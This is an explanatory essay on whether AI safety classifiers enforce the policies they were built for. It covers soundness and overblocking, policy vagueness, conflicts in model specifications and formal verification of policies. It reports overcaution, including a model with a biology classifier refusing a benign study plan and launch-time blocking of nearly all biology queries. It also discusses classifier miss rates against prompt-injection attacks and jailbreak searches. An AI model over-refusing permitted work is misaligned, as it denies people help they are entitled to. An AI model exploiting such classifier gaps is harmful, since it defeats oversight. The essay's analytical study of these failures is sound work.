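# Who certifies the certifier: checking that a safety classifier enforces the policy it was built for

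## What does it mean for a safety classifier to match its policy?

A safety classifier (also called a guard or guardrail) is a program, usually a trained model, that reads an AI system's inputs or outputs and allows or blocks them according to a policy. The policy prohibits certain material, such as instructions for making a virus more contagious or a command that would wipe a company's database. The classifier typically runs alongside a larger language model as one of several layers of defence, because the larger model's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails.

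The classifier can read the user's prompt before the model answers, or the model's output before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes both arrangements for its model Claude Fable 5. If the model is an agent, which runs commands and uses tools, a classifier can also check each action before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one that examines every tool call of a programming assistant and blocks those that look irreversible or destructive. Some systems have separate classifiers for input and output, while others have a single classifier that reads the whole exchange; *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the two designs. Some blocked requests go to a less capable model and others get no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

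Most classifiers learn their policy indirectly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that, in the traditional method, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under the policy, and the classifier is trained to reproduce those labels. The classifier never receives the policy as an input, so it has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take both a written policy and a text as input, and judge the text under that policy.

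### From a score to a set of texts

Many trained classifiers base their verdict on a numerical score. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction. A neural network turns the text into a list of numbers x. A final layer computes a weighted sum w·x + b, and the sigmoid function maps that sum to a score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold τ, and the system blocks any text that scores above it.

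*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for models that work in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the estimated probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.43, sends it to review when the classifier is too uncertain, and otherwise lets it through. A second profile, meant to catch more harmful prompts, lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35. A prompt that scores 0.40 is therefore refused under the second profile but not the first, even though the prompt and the trained model are the same. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) points out that operators can't make this adjustment when a model outputs only a text label such as "safe", because there is no score to apply a threshold to.

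Once the classifier and the threshold are fixed, every possible text has a verdict, so the texts that pass form a definite set. Computer scientists use the word "language" for any set of strings, and the set of all texts that a classifier passes is its accepted language. Call it A. Call the set of all finite strings Σ*, and the set of strings that the policy forbids F. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, set the problem up in much this way, and Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, simply define a policy as the set of forbidden outputs. Asking whether a classifier matches its policy then means comparing A with everything outside F. (In practice a verdict may also depend on the prompt that produced an output, or on how far the developer trusts the account. The members of the two sets are then texts together with their circumstances,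 and the comparison goes through as before.)

Amer and colleagues distinguish three properties. For a model that can produce any string at all, they come to this:

- A classifier is sound if it passes no forbidden output: A ∩ F = ∅.
- It is permissive if it passes every permitted output: Σ* \ F ⊆ A.
- It is exact if it is both sound and permissive: A = Σ* \ F.

Soundness or permissiveness alone is easy to achieve. A classifier that blocks everything is sound for any policy, because its accepted language is empty and so overlaps with nothing. A classifier that passes everything is trivially permissive. The interesting requirement is to be both at once. Computability theory addresses whether a program can meet that requirement and whether any general procedure could tell that it had.

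Moving the threshold trades one kind of failure for the other. When a high score signals harm, lowering τ removes some forbidden texts from the accepted language, but also some permitted ones. Anthropic made this trade deliberately with Fable 5. It set the cybersecurity classifiers to block a wide range of requests that were probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. A classifier can be exact at some threshold only if every forbidden text scores higher than every permitted one. If one forbidden text scores 0.2 and one permitted text scores 0.6, no value of τ classifies both correctly.

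The terms used in this area are easy to misread. Researchers who study verifiers, which are tools that try to prove a property of a neural network for every input in a stated set, also use the word "sound", but they apply it to the tool. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, so it can correctly report that a classifier is unsound. An older literature on programs that enforce policies on other programs as they run pairs soundness with "transparency" rather than permissiveness, as in *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018). Kezins and colleagues call a region of harmful content "formally safe" when every point in it scores above the threshold, because the classifier then flags all of it.

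### Five links

So far F has stood for "the policy", as though there were only one. There are several candidates, and they form a chain:

1. The intended policy is the set of outputs that the policy's authors would want blocked if they considered each case with care.
2. The written policy is the text, or the formal rules, meant to express that intention. It can leave out cases that the authors would have included, or sweep in cases that they would have spared.
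3. The reference labels are the verdicts, from people or from a model, against which developers train and score the classifier. Labellers can misread the written policy.
4. The trained classifier can fail to reproduce the labels, or can reproduce them on the training examples and go wrong elsewhere.
5. The verification tool can contain errors, or can prove a property that is not the one anybody cares about.

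Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes almost exactly this process. The company had launched the model with nearly all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for telling safeguarded content from allowed content, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. It generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. In the company's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model. This is a reduction in overblocking, the blocking of permitted content, if the requests that now pass are benign. The announcement gives no figure for missed violations, the forbidden outputs that get through, only an assurance that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research material.

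A test score typically measures only how well a classifier agrees with a set of labels. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of items correctly under all of several policies at once, compared with 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. "Correctly" means in agreement with a "golden set" of labels, so if a label is wrong, a model gains credit for repeating the mistake and loses credit for avoiding it.

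Whether a classifier matches its policy also depends heavily on whose policy is meant. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of safety controls for agents, tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier for harmful content, on two collections of violations. It flagged 85% of a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On attacks that smuggle instructions into an agent's working material, it flagged 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. The classifier was the same in both tests, but F was different. A classifier built around categories of harmful content covers only part of what an agent's operator wants to forbid.

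One natural response is to have something else check the classifier. A certifier is anything whose approval people take as evidence that a standard holds. The classifier is itself a certifier, since people take its pass as evidence that a text complies with the policy. If a verifier certifies the classifier, its approval is good evidence only if the verifier is sound, and establishing that requires another certifier, which raises the same question. This is a regress, and researchers have taken several steps along it. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, built a tool that checks the mathematical logic of neural-network verifiers, which experts had previously proved sound by hand. They then had to prove their own tool sound, and the tool relies on off-the-shelf solvers to check its formulas. *SoundnessBench* (2024) takes a more empirical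 approach. It tests verifiers on networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and a verifier that claims success on any of those cases is unsound.

A regress of this kind can end, because each new certifier can be smaller and simpler than the last. *LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which language models propose mathematical certificates for other programs to verify, relies at its most general step on the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, a small program that checks proofs. If the kernel were used on a safety classifier, it would determine only whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Adding certifiers at the far end of the chain would not show whether that statement expresses what the policy's writers wanted, which is a question about the first two links.

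### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a model can produce only 10,000 outputs. The policy's authors would, on reflection, want 100 of them blocked, but the policy they write forbids 90 of those and nothing else. Suppose too that the labels follow the written policy without error and that the classifier agrees with every label, so it blocks 90 outputs and passes 9,910. The classifier is exact with respect to the written policy, but it is permissive and not sound with respect to the intended policy, because it passes 10 outputs that should be blocked. No test that uses those labels can reveal this, because the labels mark all 10 as permitted.

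Now let the classifier err as well. It misses 9 of the 90 outputs that the written policy names. It also blocks 99 of the 9,900 outputs that nobody wants blocked, which is one in a hundred. And it passes all 10 of the outputs that the policy's authors forgot. The missed violations come to 9 + 10 = 19, and the accepted language has 10,000 − 81 − 99 = 9,820 members. Judged by the intended policy, the candidates compare as follows:

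| Classifier | Blocked | Missed violations | Overblocked | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Blocks everything | 10,000 | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Agrees perfectly with the written policy | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Errs as described | 180 | 19 | 99 | 118 |

Tested against the labels, the erring classifier would appear to miss 9 of 90 violations, or 10%. It actually misses 19 of 100. Overall accuracy hides this gap almost completely, because the classifier agrees with the labels on 98.92% of outputs and with the authors' intention on 98.82%. A classifier that passes everything would match the authors' intention more often, on 99% of outputs, so missed violations and overblocking need to be counted separately.

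The test can also penalize a classifier for moving closer to what the policy's writers wanted. If the classifier happens to block 4 of the 10 forgotten outputs, perhaps because they resemble others that the policy names, its missed violations fall to 15. But the labels mark those 4 outputs as permitted, so the test counts them as overblocking. Further training on the same labels would push the classifier to pass them.

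### Proved, measured, not yet broken

The example is small enough to list and check every output. Nobody can do that with real text, so people support claims about a classifier in other ways, and these claims differ in meaning.

Some claims have a proof that covers every input in a stated set. For example, a policy might forbid any text containing a phrase from a fixed list. Amer and colleagues note that a very simple machine can read a text once, symbol by symbol, and decide whether a listed phrase occurs. A classifier built on that machine enforces the list exactly on every possible string. Kezins and colleagues, however, prove theorems about regions in the space of numbers inside a classifier, so the set their proofs cover is not a list of texts.

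Other claims report a rate measured on a sample. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic found that the classifier for its programming assistant blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. On a collection of synthetic attacks by the firm Apollo Research, improvements to the classifier reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate on real traffic. False-positive rates also vary between samples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Applying a rate from one sample to other texts requires a separate argument that they are similar in the relevant ways.

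Other claims report that people have searched for a failure and not found one. When Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026 that access to Fable 5 would return the next day, it said that no universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours) had yet been found and that expert researchers were still looking. Such a claim is better than an "untested expectation", which Amer and colleagues contrast with proof and measurement. How much better depends on who searched, how hard and with what access. Kezins and colleagues point out that testing by attack can rule out only the attacks tried.

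A classifier is sound only if it catches every output the policy forbids, so a single confirmed miss shows that it is unsound. A classifier with a measured miss rate of 7% is therefore unsound with respect to the policy behind the test. How much its failures matter depends partly on who chooses the inputs. The erring classifier in the example passes 19 forbidden outputs among 9,820, and an ordinary user might never come across one. An attacker who is looking for them needs only one, so, as Amer and colleagues observe, a small average error puts no limit on the loss when an adversary chooses the inputs.

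## Can the intended policy be written down as a definite set of outputs?

A proof relates things that somebody has stated exactly, such as a classifier and a list of banned phrases. It can't establish that a written policy matches what its writers intended, because the intention hasn't been stated exactly. If they write out their intention to compare the two, they produce a second written policy, which may also differ from what they intended. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this in setting up their theorems, where they treat how people arrive at a policy as a separate question.

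People can test a written policy by picking an output, working out what the policy implies, and asking its writers what they would want on reflection. A single mismatch shows that the policy is wrong somewhere, while agreement shows only that it is right on the cases tried. This also assumes that the writers have a settled verdict on each case, and often they don't. So the written policy might describe the wrong set of outputs, or the writers' intention might not pick out a definite set at all.

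### Where the indefiniteness comes from

Some of the indefiniteness in a policy comes from vague words. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart later described such rules as having "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for a slightly different problem. A word can be precise for every case anyone has met and still be unclear in an unforeseen one, such as a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought more exact rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can write a rule for a case they haven't imagined.

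Some categories in safety policies are much vaguer than others. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had one model label the same 392 test conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them from published taxonomies. Depending on which two definitions were compared, the labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. A short definition of non-violent crime doesn't settle whether it includes copyright infringement, drug manufacture or hacking, so two companies that both promise to block it may be enforcing very different policies.

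A second source is conflict between clauses that are each clear. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, a model should carry out text transformations without comment when a program will consume the result, but it should also point out false premises. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", to feed into an automated system. Flagging the error violates the first clause, and translating silently violates the second. If a policy forbids whatever any clause forbids, it forbids both translations, and a sound classifier has to block them both. The resulting set of outputs is definite, but presumably nobody wanted it.

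Verdicts can also depend on circumstances outside the text. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, describe two chatbot users. One asks for a draft of a defamatory message about a coworker, which shows an intent to harass even if the model refuses. The other asks for a summary of a public forum thread and has no such intent, but the summary may repeat harassment of a real person. Their policies therefore label intent and content separately. The labels cover the whole conversation because an attacker can build up to something harmful through messages that each look benign.

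Including the conversation accounts for earlier messages but not for the recipient. Suppose the same explanation of a software flaw, following the same conversation, goes to both the engineer who maintains the software and someone planning a break-in. If the policy is meant to block only the second, no classifier that sees just the conversation can enforce it exactly, however well the policy is drafted. Its drafters can only choose a presumption about unknown recipients. Amer and colleagues represent a recipient as a function from messages to actions, and count a message as forbidden if it leads that recipient to a harmful action. This gives a definite set of forbidden messages for each recipient, but the set may differ between recipients.

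Finally, people revise their standards while applying them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) studied developers grading the outputs of language models and called this "criteria drift". The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but reading the outputs led them to change the criteria. Teachers do something similar when they adjust a marking scheme after the first few scripts and then regrade them. If the same happens with a safety policy, "what the authors would want if they considered each case with care" may depend on which cases they considered first. The paper adds that replacing the underlying model can restart the process, because a new model produces new kinds of output.

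### Conflicts and disagreements in published policies

Several groups have tried to measure these problems. Most studied documents that govern a whole model's behaviour, which are broader than a typical classifier's policy, so the rates below don't apply directly to classifiers.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where principles conflict. They took 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write user requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and a model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation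 of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, taking the majority verdict of three judge models. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models tested. In a random sample, all five models failed the check in 1.1% of scenarios. Where these five models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. Across finer bands of disagreement, it rose from 0.7% in the lowest to 9.7% in the highest. If five models give very different answers and none complies, perhaps no compliant answer exists. They found examples that fit this explanation, including some where helping the user carried a risk but refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

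The judges disagreed too. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one answer gave a parent a homeschooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge passed it because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because the omission sacrificed accuracy. The failure rate also depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. If an answer fails whenever any judge objects, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single rate.

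Xie and colleagues object to inferring defects in a document from models' behaviour. Models may disagree because their training differed, and outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used for each model. A real conflict can also go unnoticed if every model happens to resolve it the same way. They instead audited the text of the August 18, 2026 version, which they split into 405 rules, each with a precondition P and a required behaviour Q. Two rules of equal authority conflict if, given the document's own exceptions and examples, there is a possible situation in which both preconditions hold and no behaviour satisfies both requirements. A model searched groups of related rules for such conflicts. For each one, it had to supply a concrete situation and an argument that the document didn't already resolve the conflict.

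The search produced 13 candidate conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed 5 of them. When the same model didn't have to provide evidence, it reported 221 candidates, of which only 3 held up. Most of the others failed because an exception or a worked example elsewhere in the document had already dealt with the problem. One of the 5 confirmed conflicts looks doubtful. A mother describes putting her child at risk and writes, "Tell me I'm not a bad mom." One clause allows but doesn't require the model to be polite to avoid making self-image worries worse, and another forbids flattery. A model that withholds the reassurance breaks neither clause, so the two don't conflict by the researchers' own definition. The other cases are more convincing. For instance, the Model Spec requires models to obey local law and to tell users when legal requirements have caused an omission, but a local law might forbid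 that disclosure. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. The method compares rules two at a time, so it would miss a conflict that arises only among three.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of vagueness. It took 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic had published for Claude and asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. That rule is too abstract to build a classifier on alone, but people also disagree about practical rules. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026),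 human annotators judged whether AI agents had complied with a policy, and their raw agreement stayed between 0.65 and 0.74. Their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the criterion to outcomes, partly because the annotators no longer had to judge what the agent should have done, a question that had divided them.

Even a list of clear principles can leave open how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes testing for this by keeping the principles fixed and applying them with different procedures, such as a majority vote among the principles, a ranking of them, or a model that reads the whole list and decides. If the procedures give different verdicts, none of them is necessarily wrong, because the document doesn't specify which procedure to use.

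### Can anyone specify harm?

Researchers disagree about what this means for claims of safety. Some hold that nobody can call a system safe without first stating what would count as a failure, since otherwise no observation could count against the claim. They include supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", a family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI system's outputs against a written specification and a model of the world. These supporters don't usually try to define harm in general. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that will make only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The list is a definite set, although people had to use judgement to draw it up.

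Critics reply that engineers can break down "the building stays up" into the strength of particular beams, but a system that can talk about anything can do harm in any way that words can, and every list of harms will leave some out. They ask what a specification against exploiting human psychology would look like. They also complain that supporters cite powerful general-purpose AI to argue for guarantees, but switch to closed technical domains to show that guarantees are feasible.

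Supporters of specification answer that building codes cover far more than collapse, including air quality and fire exits, and that the difficulty of writing a specification doesn't excuse having none. They seem right that calling a classifier safe requires a stated standard, but a classifier can meet it and still let through something the people who wrote the standard would have wanted blocked. Both camps could accept this. They disagree about how much of the policy is left unstated, and whether anyone can make that part small enough to be acceptable.

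There is some evidence that careful drafting can make a policy much more definite. Berlin and Swanda replaced one-paragraph definitions with long documents (over 300 lines for harassment) that include decision rules and worked examples. On a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, weighted to reflect ordinary traffic, pairs of models reading the paragraphs had disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long documents, disagreement among the stronger models fell below 3 per 1,000. The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4. But most ordinary conversations are easy to classify, and an attacker can look for the ones that aren't. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they interpret the policy as its writers intended.

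Some drafters may not want to settle everything. He and colleagues note that a broad legal standard can adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and that legislators who disagree can sometimes unite behind an ambiguous text. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, looked for this unifying effect in two large public consultations. The more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents.

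### Writing the policy too strictly on purpose

One reply to the critics is that a written policy can be stricter than the intention instead of matching it exactly. Let F be the set of outputs that the policy writers would want blocked, and let W be a larger, definite set that contains all of F. A classifier that passes nothing in W also passes nothing in F. In symbols, if F ⊆ W and A ∩ W = ∅, then A ∩ F = ∅, where A is the classifier's accepted language. The policy writers therefore need to be confident only that W contains F, and don't need to know F's exact boundary.

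This helps because it is much easier to say "the forbidden biology is all somewhere in biology" than to draw the line within the subject. But F ⊆ W is still a claim about the unwritten intention, and no proof can establish it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 possible outputs, the policy writers want to block 100 and forbid 1,000 in the hope of including them all. If they succeed, a classifier that follows the policy exactly misses nothing and blocks 900 harmless outputs, about 9% of the harmless total. If they overlooked one kind of harm, the classifier still blocks at least 900 harmless outputs and also misses some violations. A list of permitted items is safer in this respect, since people can review every item on it. That works up to a point for DNA sequences, but hardly at all for conversation, where almost every useful reply is new.

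Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, and then had to narrow the restriction. Strictness caused the same kind of problem in stress tests by Zhang and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4, running with a classifier aimed at biological risks, refused to give a user a study plan for synthetic biology. They also note that their scenarios contained relatively few genuine biological and chemical dangers, because safety measures had blocked many attempts to generate them. Their data therefore show the drawbacks of strictness better than its benefits.

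Amer and colleagues go further and argue that overblocking can be a safety problem. A research tool might withhold the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, or a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar approach needed to spot a vulnerability. A filter might even block the argument that would have exposed a flaw in the policy, and then the lack of criticism in the outputs that pass would be weak evidence that the policy is sound. They present these as possibilities and don't claim that any particular filter has done this. Still, anyone who defends a strict policy as the safer choice should give some account of what it blocks.

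### Examples, undecided cases, appeals and versions

The most common remedy is to attach worked examples to the clauses. In Berlin and Swanda's system, a disagreement between models from different companies triggers a search for the passage that caused it. A model drafts a fix, and a person accepts or rejects it. Their long documents were produced by many rounds of this, but three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the sampled conversations. When the researchers checked some of these by hand, most were ambiguous, with each model citing a different provision of the same document. More than 30 involved role-play aimed at real people, and in more than 20 a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for education. Often a person could decide only by adding their own view of how suspicious to be of the user. The documents set a level of caution for each category, but different models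 interpreted "high" or "moderate" differently.

Clarifying a policy to settle ambiguous cases may also change the policy. He et al. had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until simulated interpreters agreed about them. One rule went from "must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" to "must not promote or condone" them, and the average disagreement score fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial shift in meaning. Yet a neutral encyclopedia entry on Roman slavery arguably fails the original rule, because it doesn't oppose slavery, but it passes the new one. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

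Another approach is to allow for undecided cases. Dong and colleagues ask readers whether the policy permits each case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Suppose a school rule states that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. A reader may reasonably answer no to both questions. Dong and colleagues assign this response x = 0.5, with 1 for "permitted" and 0 for "prohibited", and score the ambiguity of the case as 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average over all readers. If four readers out of five say the case is permitted and one says it is prohibited, x̄ is 0.8 and the score is 0.64. If all five answer no to both questions, x̄ is 0.5 and the score is 1, the maximum, so a case can score as more ambiguous when readers agree than when they disagree.

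Adding a third verdict, "unsure", to a yes-or-no label makes it possible to record that the policy doesn't settle a case. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives a rule for combining verdicts, based on Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic. If an output violates any clause, it violates the policy. If it violates none but the verdict on at least one clause is "unsure", the verdict on the whole policy is "unsure". An output complies only if it clears every clause. This differs from BanglaVeilGuard's practice of sending a text to review when the classifier is uncertain, because a classifier can be uncertain about a case that the policy settles and confident about one that the policy leaves open.

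The third verdict, "undecided", makes the labels more accurate, but a running system still has to do something with the text. Blocking every undecided case is deliberate over-strictness again, and allowing them all means accepting some harm. Having people review them takes time and money. It can also be unclear which cases count as undecided.

If people decide the open cases, someone has to be able to correct their decisions. Courts have appeals, binding precedents and records of legislators' intent, and He and colleagues point out that the procedures for training models on written principles have nothing comparable. Amer and colleagues call for ways to contest both refused and accepted outputs, with reviewers who have the information, time and authority to change the policy. Accepted outputs are likely to be harder to contest, because users who obtain something forbidden have every reason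 to keep quiet about it. An appeal body that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about wrongful refusals, and its precedents may gradually loosen the policy.

All these remedies change the written policy, so developers also need to track its versions. In Berlin and Swanda's design, editing a single document regenerates the labelling instructions, classification prompts and test suites. This keeps them consistent with each other, but it can't show that the new version is closer to the intended policy than the old one. A classifier that scored well against one version may also score badly against the next without having changed, and the old labels are least reliable on the cases that led to the revision.

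## Can a written policy be turned into formal rules without changing its meaning?

Once drafters settle on a written policy, they may translate it into logic so that a program called a solver can work out which rules, if any, a case breaks. When a language model does the translation, researchers call it "autoformalization". The solver uses only the formulas, so its result applies to the policy only if the translation preserved the meaning. There is usually no formal original to compare the translation with.

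### From a document to a verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and an undated version by An, Bayless and colleagues gives detailed results.

The service first splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a parental leave policy with the variables isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave. Under one rule, an employee who is full-time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible. The service then merges variables from different passages that seem to mean the same thing. The company can inspect, test and correct the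 result.

A second translation happens whenever the chatbot answers a question. Suppose an employee writes that she is full-time and has worked there for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot replies that she can. Three language models independently translate this exchange into two premises (isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave = true), and a solver checks whether their translations have the same meaning. By default, the service reports an ambiguous translation if even one differs.

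The solver then looks for a situation in which the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. If there is none, the claim follows, and the result is "Valid". If the rules and premises imply that the claim is false, the result is "Invalid". If they allow the claim to be either true or false, the result is "Satisfiable", and if the premises contradict the rules, the result is "Impossible". The service doesn't block anything itself, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, but a company that sends out only Valid answers has in effect built a classifier.

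In an example from An and colleagues, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10% tax applies to the "final expense". The total is $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it, and two Claude models asked to check the answer agree. The solver finds a cheaper option that they missed. Visitors can buy $1 credits for 60 cents, and although using them cuts the discount to 25%, the total falls to $35.34. But this total is correct only if "final expense" means what the visitor actually spends. If the tax applied to the full admission fee instead, using credits would cost $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. Running the solver doesn't establish which reading the park intended.

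### What the 99% measures

AWS has advertised "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses since *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the claim in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) without naming a dataset or defining accuracy.

An and colleagues do report a figure above 99%, for a measure they call soundness. It is 1 minus the number of faulty answers marked Valid, divided by the number of all answers tested. They took questions and answers about 59 policy documents, with 377 correct answers and 186 that should not pass. They made most of the faulty answers mechanically, by removing a condition, negating a claim or merging contradictory conditions. They tested every answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in all:

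| | Marked Valid | Not marked Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 169 | 962 |
| Faulty answer | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it recognized only 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%), and its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. Of the 179 answers it marked Valid, 10 (5.6%) were faulty. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which tests ways of checking formalized mathematics, uses this last measure as its main one and calls it the accepted-error rate.

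Soundness counts every result other than Valid as a negative, including ambiguous translations and failures to translate, so abstaining never lowers it. A program that always abstained would score 100%, and one that marked everything Valid would still score 67%, because two thirds of the answers were correct. A rival system, LINC, scored 99.9% while failing to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher by abstaining, so they also report the share of correct answers recognized. They chose soundness because their customers wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Someone relying on a particular Valid verdict would care more about the 5.6%.

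The test has the merit of covering both translations. Nobody had corrected the formal policies beforehand, and the labels come from people's answers to questions about the prose documents. The researchers point out, however, that the test's faulty answers may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make in practice.

They also had people correct the formalization of Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. On 62 test cases, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0, and the number of correct answers recognized rose from 11 of 44 to 20. They held out only about a third of the cases during the corrections, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to the test cases.

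### One refund rule, two translations

Suppose a shop's policy says "refunds within 30 days unless the item was opened". A translator might use the variables days, opened and refund, and write either of these:

- One-way: if days ≤ 30 and the item is unopened, then refund.
- Two-way: refund if, and only if, days ≤ 30 and the item is unopened.

Logic textbooks usually translate "unless" the first way, while most customers would probably understand the second. AWS recommends the if-then form for most rules, which may lead people to write the one-way version and forget to add its converse. The two versions agree about an unopened kettle bought 10 days ago, but not about an opened one:

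| Kettle bought 10 days ago | Chatbot's answer | One-way rule | Two-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened | Refund | Valid | Valid |
| Opened | Refund | Satisfiable | Invalid |
| Opened | No refund | Satisfiable | Valid |

With the one-way rule, a shop that sends out only Valid answers blocks a correct refusal, while a shop that blocks only Invalid answers lets the chatbot promise a refund that the customer isn't entitled to.

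A solver can find values that make one version true and the other false, such as days = 10, opened = true, refund = true. Someone who knows the policy then has to decide whether that customer should get a refund. If not, the case becomes a permanent test, which the one-way rule fails.

Suppose a later section of the policy says faulty items qualify for a refund even if opened. If the translation leaves this out, the two-way rule wrongly refuses a refund for a broken kettle. A similar error occurred with Ryanair's policy, which first denies refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, and later makes exceptions. The formalization turned the denial into a rule with no exceptions. An and colleagues noticed because it had also turned one exception, for passengers denied boarding, into a separate rule, which contradicted the first. If the formalization had left that exception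 out, there would have been no contradiction to reveal the error.

### Checking a translation with nothing to compare it to

The easiest thing to check is whether the formulas are well formed, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 mathematical statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean. Of these, 198 compiled, but only 131 passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers judged 13 of the 67 that compiled but failed this check to be faithful. In the *interwhen* (2026) system, a model writes a specification from a policy, then writes checking code with a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy, so if the model misread the policy, the code would reproduce the error.

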